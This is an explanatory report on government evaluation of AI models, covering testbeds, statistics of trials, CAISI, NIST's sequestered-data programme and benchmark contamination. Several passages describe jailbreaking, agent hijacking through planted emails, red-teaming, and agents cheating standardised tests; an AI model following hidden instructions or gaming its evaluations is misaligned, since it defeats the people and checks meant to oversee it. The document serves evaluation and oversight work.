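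Such a game can expose gaps in the rule as well as the equipment. Suppose a mock agreement bans any training job above a certain size, and a team splits a large job into two smaller ones. The monitoring tools might record both jobs correctly while the participants still disagree about whether the team cheated. They would then have to rewrite the claim and the definition of failure, which is much easier to do during a game than after signing a treaty.

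IFP's contest is only a proposal. Even if someone ran it well, teams competing for prize money would have less at stake than governments that fear falling behind a rival, so they would probably put less effort into cheating. The organisers could also only act out agreements that somebody has thought of.

If even the type of agreement is uncertain, staff can build components that would be useful under most outcomes. For the grid model, these include a realistic simulator, a library of sensor faults and a reliable record of the model's recommendations. A regulator would need them for almost any rule, and the electricity company could use them to train its operators if no rule were adopted. IFP applies a similar test to its policy proposals on the risks of AI systems taking over AI research. It favours measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if those risks turn out to be small.

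Experts can also write scenarios. Grid operators might describe the worst nights they have worked, and lawyers might describe the rules that could follow a major blackout. Staff then work backwards from each scenario to the measurements they would need. NIST's outline has a simple version, in which evaluators interview users and then test a system against the needs those users described. But experts can all overlook the same possibility. American agencies once thought on-site inspection in the Soviet Union was hopeless, and a panel of their officials would probably have left it out of every scenario. It helps to ask people who disagree with each other, and to keep at least one scenario that most of them consider unlikely.

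### Prizes and testbeds

A government that wants a new tool can also offer a prize for it. IFP recommends both prizes and testbeds for tools that verify what AI chips are doing. In its view, prizes work well when the organisers can state a clear goal but don't know which team or method is best. The organisers pay only those who reach the goal, so failed attempts cost them little.

IFP's candidates for a prize include working out what a computing cluster is doing from its *telemetry*, the measurements that equipment reports about its own operation, such as power draw. Organisers could record telemetry from known jobs, hide the labels and count each contestant's correct answers. Another candidate is speeding up cryptographic proofs about AI computations. Organisers could check whether each proof is valid and time how long it took.

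All five parts of the requirement have to be ready before a contest opens, because contestants will do exactly what wins the prize. A prize based on the first version of the grid requirement would have rewarded developers for imitating three experienced operators. The organisers might have noticed the mistake only after paying the winner, whereas the same mistake set the testbed back by one trial.

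A testbed is a better choice than a prize contest when people have to handle and break a tool to learn what to require of it. IFP wants shared hardware on which teams can tamper with verification components and even destroy them. Contestants for its simpler prizes would get neither hardware nor money in advance. That keeps a contest cheap and open to anyone, but teams that cannot afford their own equipment may be unable to compete for some prizes.

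A prize can follow a testbed. Testbed staff find out what to measure, and the prize then attracts people the testbed would never have hired. The proposed contest with mock agreements would combine the two methods, because the organisers would supply hardware and research budgets and use prizes to encourage cheating. A 2010 law allows American agencies to run prize competitions, and private donors may fund them.

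### When to stop revising

Staff cannot use a formula to decide when a requirement is finished, but they can look for some signs: failures in the last few rounds led them to change the tool and not the requirement, a deliberately bad model fails the test, and a second team working only from the written text gets the same results as the first. After that, the main question is how many trials they need.

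Suppose staff run 30 sessions under the latest grid requirement and none fails. Let *p* be the true failure rate. If the sessions are independent, the chance that *n* of them in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

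*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 30 clean sessions, the bound is about 10 per cent (9.5 per cent without the approximation). The true rate may be far lower, but the trials cannot rule out a failure rate of almost one session in ten. Staff need about 300 clean sessions to get the bound below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to get it below 0.1 per cent. A single failure in *n* sessions raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so staff would then need roughly 475 sessions to reach 1 per cent.

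If each session takes an hour, 300 of them would occupy one operator for nearly two months. The Department of Defense wants testers to find problems like this while the requirement is still a draft. The regulator might pay for the sessions, accept a looser threshold, or get part of the evidence from cheaper simulated trials without operators.

The calculation is also easy to misuse. If the developer changes the model after a failure, the earlier clean sessions were with a different model and may no longer count. Repeated attempts also make a clean batch more likely by chance. A model that fails 10 per cent of the time has about a 4 per cent chance of getting through 30 sessions without a failure. If the developer runs ten such batches, making changes between them that don't help, the chance of at least one clean batch rises to about 35 per cent. Staff should therefore report every batch,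 including those before the successful one.

The sessions must also resemble the situations the claim covers. Evaluators learn little about a winter storm from thirty sessions in which the same line fails on the same summer afternoon. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, describes a similar point in the institute's statistical guidance, which distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and evaluators have to calculate them differently.

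The 3/*n* bound fails against an opponent who adapts, because it holds only if future cases arise in the same way as the trials did, and an attacker chooses the cases. If one pattern of false sensor readings in a million makes the grid model recommend something disastrous, staff who sample patterns at random could run 3,000 trials without seeing it. An attacker who finds the pattern can use it every time, which brings the failure rate under attack close to 100 per cent. The inspectors in Chen and colleagues' example had the same problem with a host who could move the warhead before each visit.

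A requirement about attackers therefore needs a different measure. Staff could give a red team of five specialists a copy of the model and two weeks, and record whether they find a harmful pattern and how long it takes. Finding one proves that the weakness exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that there is none, because a real attacker may have more time or a better idea. The report should therefore describe how skilled the red team was and what it tried.

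Sometimes staff have to stop revising because the regulator needs a rule by a certain date. They can then recommend fixing the parts that have been stable for several rounds, such as the definition of failure, and leaving the threshold provisional. NIST notes that evaluation results generally hold only for a time, especially for AI, because the environment changes and some systems keep learning. A review date is therefore sensible even for a requirement that seems finished.

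### From trial to rule

A working requirement is not binding until someone with authority adopts it. This can happen through a technical standard, a contract or a regulator's supervision of a product.

The standards route is slow. NIST plans to turn its outline into a full draft and send it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If that committee proposes the project and its international counterpart accepts, experts from many countries will negotiate the text. NIST would then have no more influence than a typical contributor. Companies can ignore the resulting standard unless a law or contract refers to it.

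NIST took comments on the outline until 12 September 2025 but does not seem to have published the full draft. Its project page lists the testing standard as a "draft outline", and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such initiatives, has listed it as "processing consultation" since the day comments closed. Even a finished standard would not include a threshold for a grid model, because NIST considers the field too fast-moving for detailed technical rules and wants only a general framework for deriving requirements from objectives.

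Contracts can be a quicker way to set requirements, because a government can require something of its suppliers without passing a law. National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, describes how this works for aircraft. The office in charge of a purchase writes a master plan with thresholds, evaluation criteria and the points at which officials decide whether to continue. Developmental testers check whether the aircraft meets the technical terms of the contract. Operational testers then check whether ordinary crews can carry out a mission with it in realistic conditions. If the crews can't, the aircraft goes back to the developmental testers. Testing for the grid requirement shifted in a similar way when staff stopped testing the model alone and brought in operators.

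The National Academies found that this sequence had worked well for most weapons for 70 years but failed for AI, because developers keep retraining a model after it enters service. At the time, the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and buying AI, and one speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this". Because of the retraining, a contract for an AI system needs a clause specifying which changes to the model require the supplier to repeat which tests. Aircraft contracts could often do without such a clause. Contracts also bind only the supplier that signs them, so a good requirement may never reach the rest of the industry.

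Regulatory sandboxes offer a third route in the European Union. Every member state must set up at least one by August 2027, according to Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*. Companies take part voluntarily, and start-ups and small firms get the core services free. The national authority advises the company on its legal duties, sometimes with technical tests, and the results go into an Exit Report that can support later audits.

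A 2026 amendment, the "digital omnibus", postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for systems built into products. It is still very unclear how companies will have to show compliance. Buscemi and colleagues argue that nobody can prescribe the metrics, thresholds and test methods in advance, because systems, sectors and risks differ. An Exit Report covers only one system, so it cannot settle a threshold for an industry. The Act requires the AI Office, an EU body, to collect findings from all the sandboxes. Those findings could inform later guidance or standards, but they have to be comparable, and today's testing tools produce results in formats that are hard to combine.

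Buscemi and colleagues therefore drew up 11 requirements for the infrastructure of a sandbox, not for the AI system being tested. Staff must be able to choose tests and thresholds for each case, use outside tools and add new ones without rebuilding the software. The software must store all results in a common format and produce reports from them automatically. Officials, lawyers and engineers must each have a view of the results that suits their work, and access only to the information they are entitled to. The core software must be open to inspection and able to run on the company's own premises. It also needs protection against attack and a log that reveals tampering.

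Their open-source software, the Configurator, is meant to meet all 11 requirements. They used part of it in one real sandbox case, where it helped combine and report results and contributed to an official Exit Report. They say the pilot did not exercise five of the requirements, including the freedom to choose tests and thresholds for each case, which is the most important one when a rule is still unsettled. The pilot is some evidence that the reporting works, but it doesn't show that authorities in different countries could pool their findings.

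### When the rule copies the test

On all these routes, officials risk making a rule out of whatever the testbed happened to measure. A testbed already has the instruments, data and staff to run its test, so its measure is the easiest to adopt. If a regulator had adopted the first version of the grid requirement, suppliers would have trained their models to agree with panels of experts. Scores would have risen, but the models might still have failed when a sensor froze.

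This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people make it a target. Analysts at the defence research organisation CNA (2022) give military examples, including body counts in the Vietnam War and the readiness rates of fighter aircraft. They explain that direct measures of whether something works are harder to manipulate, but also harder to obtain and sometimes impossible to define. For the grid model, the direct measure is whether the region has fewer blackouts. A regulator has to use a substitute because large blackouts are so rare that it could wait decades for an answer.

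Marks reports that the TEVV-Athlon draft includes a warning about Goodhart's law and recommends several complementary evaluations and real-world testing. A supplier can train a model to do well on one measure without improving it, but this is harder to do on simulated harm, operators' decisions and a red team's attacks together. Using more measures also costs more, and someone has to decide what to do when they conflict. Marks wants the people who rely on an evaluation to ask what the testers left out. If that list accompanies the requirement, a regulator can at least see that a finding of "safe with one frozen sensor" does not cover cases where two sensors freeze.

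Evaluators can also keep the test cases secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes an executive at Scale AI, a company that builds tests with CAISSI, as saying that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test and not the skill. His company has a commercial interest in selling new tests, but the problem is real, and in July 2026 NIST launched a testbed programme that uses sequestered data, which evaluators never release to developers. A regulator can still publish all five parts of the requirement and withhold only the particular line failures, much as a driving examiner withholds the route but not the rules of the road.

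Keeping test cases secret doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. A model's answers could match experts' on line failures it had never seen, and the model could still give dangerous advice. The regulator therefore has to compare test scores with what happens in control rooms after release, and change the requirement if models with good scores cause trouble. Suppliers will object that they cannot design for a requirement that keeps changing. A fixed review date, with the old version in force until then, gives them some certainty and still lets the regulator drop a measure that has stopped working.

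## How government facilities test AI models

Government facilities test AI models in two main ways. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, an electricity company can upload a model to a testbed called Mjölnir, attack it and read the results. At CAISI, a developer gives its newest model to government staff, who choose the tests and attack the model themselves. Neither facility can stop a developer from releasing a model.

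### A model's path through CAISI

The developer first decides whether to take part. If it agrees, it signs a memorandum with CAISI that sets the terms of access. According to a March presentation by NIST (2026), such memoranda provide several things, including privileged access to models before and after release and a waiver of the developer's terms of service. CAISI needs the waiver because its staff try to *jailbreak* models, or trick them into answering requests they should refuse, and companies usually forbid their customers to do this.

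Developers frequently supply models with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to, and staff who tested only the protected version could not tell. With both versions, they can measure what the model can do and how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. But the developer chooses which version to hand over and when, so the results may not apply to the model it eventually sells.

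Next, the staff build a test environment. CAISI built one to test for *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something like an email and an AI agent follows them instead of its user's. It made a copy of Google Workspace, a set of office programs, and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. In an almost empty mailbox, the planted email would be most of what the agent read, so the result would be a poor guide to how the agent would behave in a real office. Staff also decide which tools the model may use, how long it has and how many attempts it gets. Any of these choices can change the score, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing them. Staff also have to close off the test environment so that an agent cannot reach real systems.

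CAISI chooses the tasks. It has automated tests of general skill in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. For cyberattacks and for chemical and biological dangers, it draws on the TRAINS Taskforce, which it chairs. The taskforce includes experts from the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Evaluators from these and other agencies may join the testing.

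Private firms supply some of the tasks. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published with the centre in October 2026, has 600 expert-written questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. The questions are ambiguous because the same procedure could produce a useful material or a dangerous one, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. DualChem was the first benchmark from a partnership announced about 20 months earlier.

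Staff then run the tests and score the results. FedScoop reports that Scale tested about 30 advanced models on DualChem, and that they generally got half the questions right, while the best got about 67 per cent. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

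These scores do not establish whether any of the models is too dangerous to release. A working requirement needs both a quantity to measure and a threshold, and DualChem provides only the quantity. Accuracy is also only indirect evidence of how much a model would help a novice.

NIST warns that security benchmarks for attacks on the model itself often overstate how well models resist attackers who adapt. CAISI therefore built a system that repeatedly varies its more successful attacks and measures how much of this effort it takes to exploit each model. CAISI has used it to compare American and Chinese models.

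Staff also need to check how an AI agent got its answers, because a good score might mean only that the agent found a flaw in the test. CAISI has published research on how agents try to cheat in standardised tests.

Finally, CAISI shares the results with the developer in confidence and distributes findings to national security agencies. The public may not know that the test took place. The results should show the developer how its model performed and where its safeguards failed. The developer can use them to strengthen its safeguards but is not required to. If it changes the model, the agreements allow CAISI to test the model again, even after release.

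### CAISI's agreements and what happened next

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which it had renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk, *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*). Together, the agreements covered five of the leading American developers.

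NIST said at the time that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The figure is hard to interpret because it combines tests before and after release, and an evaluation could be anything from a quick automated run to weeks of expert work. It also doesn't show whether a developer changed or delayed a model because of CAISI's findings.

The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). His predecessor had lasted only days. By November the centre, now called CAISSI, still had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was filling in. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress had begun asking why in August.

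These details come from an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials also told the AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

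The centre still publishes guidance. In October, it released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, together with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, Executive Gov reported. But guidance cannot replace published test results. Developers can learn from a confidential report, while outside researchers cannot see it to check whether the test was fair or to build on it. CAISI once made such work easier by releasing the improved code for its hijacking tests.

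### The Energy Department's laboratories

The Energy Department has dedicated AI testbeds at seven of its national laboratories, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of linked computers. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* shows that much of the testbeds' work is on hardware. Sandia, for example, has a server board with 48 chips loosely modelled on the brain. Researchers want to know which designs run particular programs fastest and with the least energy, and this work has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

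Teams at the laboratories also use the testbeds to red-team AI models. The department has separate systems for open research, sensitive unclassified information and classified data. It lets other agencies use its testbeds and works with them to assess risks from cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Researchers can apply through the host laboratory to use some testbeds, while others are open only to researchers in joint projects with the department.

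Mjölnir has a narrower purpose. The department and Livermore launched it in April 2026 to test models that help with energy operations, planning and grid management. Electricity companies, grid operators, technology vendors and research institutions can use it to attack their own models. They can then measure how likely a model is to behave wrongly or unsafely, how likely it is to leak private data, and how it performs when something fails or an intruder has compromised part of the system. They can also compare several models to see which is most robust and by how much (Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026)).

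A company choosing between two models like the invented grid adviser could use Mjölnir to test which one handles false sensor readings better. The company would still have to decide whether the better one was good enough. The ranking would hold only for the attacks tested, and a different set might reverse it.

Another drawback of letting users test their own models is that a vendor could run the same attacks repeatedly, fix only the weaknesses they expose and then advertise the improved score. Sequestered data guard against this, and *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the NIST programme that uses them. But the ability to repeat attacks is what makes Mjölnir useful to a company that wants to find its own model's weaknesses before an attacker does.

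### Two facilities that may not exist yet

In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, called for a system to test each new AI model as it came out. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence was a partner in the request. Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, reported that they wanted a "harness", shared software that would let testers plug in any company's model and get results in a consistent form.

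The harness would test models on tasks from particular military missions. It would simulate stress and failing networks, launch automated attacks on the models and favour no vendor. Testers would also have to establish what counts as a good score and present it in a form commanders could act on.

The unit also wanted to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together. The last version of the grid requirement did not include this comparison.

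Continuous testing would also suit AI better than the military's traditional sequence of trials, which the National Academies found unsuitable for models that developers keep retraining. Even with a faster harness, people who understand the mission would still have to work out which abilities matter for, say, planning a supply route, and revise the tasks when the mission changes. Companies had until 24 March to respond to the call. It is unclear whether the unit has since awarded a contract, so the call is evidence only of what the Pentagon wants.

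The second facility is a proposed testbed for nuclear security. Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, collected the views of 15 experts from national laboratories on what NNSA's Office of International Nuclear Security should do about AI. The office helps other countries protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage. The paper suggests an integrated testbed for AI systems that guard nuclear sites, such as software that monitors camera footage or controls access to buildings.

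Foreign partners could visit the testbed to learn how to run such tests, companies designing new reactors could try out equipment, and regulators could evaluate systems named in licence applications. One of the experts had already tested commercial video software against staged intrusions at a security perimeter. Some parts were easy to test, but comparing products on how many intruders they caught and how many false alarms they raised took careful planning. Both measures matter because guards will soon ignore a camera system that raises the alarm for every passing animal, even if it also catches every intruder.

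The experts would probably disagree on how far the testbed should go. They generally opposed making the office a certification body or having it test large numbers of products, and preferred that it teach partners how to test. One conceded that the office would need to do some testing itself to teach it well. The testbed remains a proposal, which the paper calls a "potential" activity.

### Why evaluators have to rebuild their tests

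UK AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

A single complete run shows that the model can carry out the whole attack on that network, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often it will succeed. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, is 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes in 10 and 26 to 88 per cent for 6 in 10.

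The newer version may well be better, and other tests could support that, but the two ranges overlap too much for these runs to establish it firmly. If the two versions were equally good, chance would split the nine successes in twenty attempts at least this unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 30 to 60 per cent, evaluators would need about 40 runs of each version.

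Failures are even easier to misread. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 26 per cent, by the same calculation that gave the 3/*n* rule. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, five independent attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success, provided nobody notices the failures and fixes the weakness.

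Scores on a long test like this can also rise very suddenly. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model has the same chance *q* of getting through each step, that the steps are independent and that one failure ends the run. The chance of finishing is then

*q*^32

If the model succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, it finishes only about 3 per cent of its runs, and evaluators might conclude that it cannot carry out the attack. At 96.3 per cent it finishes 30 per cent of them, and at 98.4 per cent it finishes 60 per cent. These figures are not estimates for Mythos Preview, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often go back and try again. But they show how a small gain in reliability at each step can turn a test that nearly every run fails into one that most runs pass.

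Soon after that, the test stops being useful for comparing models. If a model and its successor both finish all ten runs, evaluators cannot tell how much better the successor is. They can learn somewhat more from the old test by recording how long each run takes or how many steps the model completes before it fails. Eventually they need a harder network, with more machines, less familiar weaknesses or defenders who react to suspicious activity. Defenders would also make the test more realistic, since a real company may disconnect a machine that behaves oddly.

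Human experts should complete a rebuilt test before models attempt it. Otherwise, if no model can finish it, evaluators may not know whether the test is hard or one of its steps is broken. Evaluators also need to run some of the same models on the old and new versions. Without this comparison, they could mistake a harder test for a weaker model when successes fall from 6 in 10 to 1 in 10.

A government cannot learn from any of these runs how to respond to a model that can finish the attack. It might want to restrict the model, warn hospitals and electricity companies, or give their security staff early access to it so they can repair their own networks.

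### What is voluntary and what is law

American developers submit their models for testing voluntarily. The main federal text is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models exceed the threshold, after consulting other officials.

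Under the order, a developer may ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order binds agencies, not developers, and states that it authorises no compulsory licence or approval before release. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn less than it would from CAISI.

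The White House completed the voluntary framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the document in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed list of cyberattack tests could help attackers. But outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible without knowing what it measures.

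The Federation of American Scientists' paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director controls both the standard and the decision on which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The federation wants research centres that already work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluations, while agencies keep the final decision. This would take extra time and money, but the centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff. They would be independent of the AI companies but not entirely of the government, because they depend on federal sponsors and already work with some of the agencies they would be checking.

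Companies have made separate promises under a voluntary accord with the White House. In December, six of them agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). An auditor hired by the company may find problems that a government tester would miss, because it can watch how the company works, but it may also be reluctant to report them for fear of losing a client.

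The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would write CAISI into law under its old name and have NIST and the Energy Department set up a joint testbed programme within a year. Companies could volunteer their models for tests. The programme would prioritise finding security weaknesses, using classified testbeds if necessary, and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

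The bill would give CAISI no new enforcement power. It defines a testbed as a place for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing", but would keep anything a company marked confidential out of public records. NIST would also normally have to reimburse the Energy Department for using its laboratories, which could limit the amount of testing because CAISI's budget is small.

The American AI Security Act, a House bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would go much further. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers of the models it covers would have to give the NSA access before release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological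 or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. That is a good reason for the government to do some of the testing, but its capacity is also limited. With a fixed deadline, the NSA would need its tests ready before the model arrived. If a new model could complete every test, evaluators would have at most 60 days to build harder ones.

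The Senate bill went to committee. The House bill was with the Energy and Commerce and the Intelligence committees in mid-November. Any bill that this Congress does not pass before it ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

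## How sensitive test data and results are protected

Suppose the electricity company in the grid example brings its control-room records to a government testbed, and the developer brings its model. The testbed then holds four things that someone wants to keep secret: the test questions, the model's weights, the company's data and, after testing, the results.

Staff must keep the test questions from the developer and from anyone who might post them online, where developers collect text for training. If the questions leak, the score no longer measures what the regulator wanted to measure, and staff have to write new questions. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, since a detailed question about making a nerve agent can teach the reader something about how to make one.

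The *weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. The weights must be kept from rivals, criminals and foreign governments, and testers can often do their work without seeing them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on consultations with 39 experts and lists seven security risks of giving outsiders access to a model, including theft, tampering, stolen login details and access that continues after the test is over. Google, whose models such precautions would protect, supported the work. According to the paper, fear of these risks also leads developers to restrict access so much that evaluators lack the information they need for a proper test.

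The company's data show where its network is weakest and how individual operators behaved during an incident. A leak could expose the network to attack and the operators to blame, so attackers must not see the data, and the developer should see only what the test requires. Such a leak would be harder to remedy than a leaked test question, which staff can replace in a week or two, because the company cannot replace its network.

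The *results* may include a list of false sensor readings that make the model black out a region. The developer needs that list to repair the model, and attackers must not get it before the repair is done. But other electricity companies and the people whose power the model may cut have good reason to know that it failed. More outsiders have a legitimate claim to see the results than to see any of the other three secrets.

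### When a model has already seen the questions

A test is *contaminated* if a model's training data included some of the test's questions or answers. This can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where public tests are posted.

Let *c* be the share of questions that the model saw in training. Then

measured score = *c* × (accuracy on seen questions) + (1 − *c*) × (accuracy on unseen questions)

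Suppose a model has already seen 20 per cent of the test questions and gets 95 per cent of those right, but only 60 per cent of the rest. Its measured score is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67 per cent, although its true ability is 60 per cent. Another model that had seen none of the questions and scored 65 per cent would rank below it.

The inflation is *c* times the gap between the model's accuracy on seen and unseen questions, here 0.2 × 35 = 7 points, so it grows as accuracy on unseen questions falls. With the same 20 per cent of questions seen, a model with a true score of 90 per cent gains only one point, while one with a true score of 5 per cent appears to score 23 per cent. Contamination therefore distorts scores most on hard tests, which evaluators rely on to judge new models.

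The effect of a false score depends on the test. If a test measures whether a model can plan a cyberattack, contamination exaggerates the danger. If it measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests, contamination can hide the danger, because the model may have learned to refuse only the requests in the test.

Evaluators who knew *c* and the accuracy on seen questions could work backwards to the true score. They rarely know either.

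### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write its own fix. Automatic tests that the model does not see then check its work. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers had screened 1,699 problems for unfair ones, with three engineers reviewing each problem. Developers came to quote the score whenever they released a model. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives OpenAI's reasons for no longer doing so.

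To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original programmer's fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have given hints, so OpenAI had another model check for hints in the clearest cases. The audit is good evidence that contamination happened, but it does not include an estimate of *c*, so nobody can use it to correct the published scores.

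OpenAI also found that many of the problems were faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests were too strict and rejected correct repairs. One test, for example, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

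The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a model often failed, though people sometimes quote it as if it covered the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems OpenAI found are about 16 per cent of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 it did not audit. If nobody could solve those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

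Contamination and faulty questions also make each other worse. A programmer who has never seen the original repair has little chance of guessing the name of a function that the question doesn't mention, but a model trained on that repair may reproduce it. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled a setting required by the tests from the software's release notes.

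OpenAI has some interest in blaming the test, because it sells models that lose marks on these problems. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### NIST's sequestered testbed

AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), the sequestered-data programme that NIST launched in July 2026, is meant to prevent this kind of contamination.

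The programme's data providers each submit an original dataset that others cannot get and a meaningful task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models do that task. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and measures. NIST hosts the tests as a neutral third party. In the programme's road map, NIST (2026) plans to test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, and to choose early data providers by how easy their test would be to add and how much difference it would make.

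The first three tasks all involve images. NIST describes them in its *AITE Overview* and lists scores in its *AITE Test Results* for the only model tested on them by mid-August 2026. NIST identifies the model only as "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tasks.

| Test | What the model has to do | Trials | Score, with 95% confidence interval |
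|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Look at part of a measurement chart and give the probability that it shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Human genome | Look at an image of a small region of the genome and decide whether a list of variants in it is correct | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety | Look at three still frames from a video and decide whether they show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

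Quantum dots are tiny structures that can trap single electrons, and physicists currently spend a lot of time adjusting them by hand. The genome score combines the error rates for wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a list. If it is their plain average, as its name suggests, flipping a coin would score about 0.5, so the example model did slightly worse than chance. The public safety score also combines two error rates but weights them differently, so a reader needs the weights to know whether 0.069 is good.

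These scores mainly show that NIST's process can take in a model and produce a result with an error margin. The evaluation period was due to begin in August, and NIST does not seem to have published any results for outside participants' models since then.

NIST plans four phases without fixed dates. In the first, it will accept very few outside tests and models and use them to work out its procedures with collaborators. In the second, it will accept a few more and try a wider variety of tasks and measuring methods. In the third, it will accept large numbers, and in the fourth it will keep growing and adapt to new needs. The finished programme would run automatically and offer hundreds of tests.

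NIST also wants AITE to become secure enough for *controlled unclassified information*, unclassified official material that law or government policy restricts. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a page of answers for participants, NIST already promises to protect submitted data and models as if they were controlled unclassified information. But the road map lists the ability to handle agencies' own operational data of this kind among the aims for the finished programme, so an electricity regulator with restricted network records might have to wait.

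Sequestering test questions protects them only if no one who knows them takes the test. A data provider that also builds models would know the answers to its own test, so NIST would have to bar it from that test or at least mark its score. NIST also warns against expecting a model's results on a few datasets to hold for new data and tasks, so even a good score on 10,000 uncontaminated genome images measures performance only on genome images.

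### Where the model and the data meet

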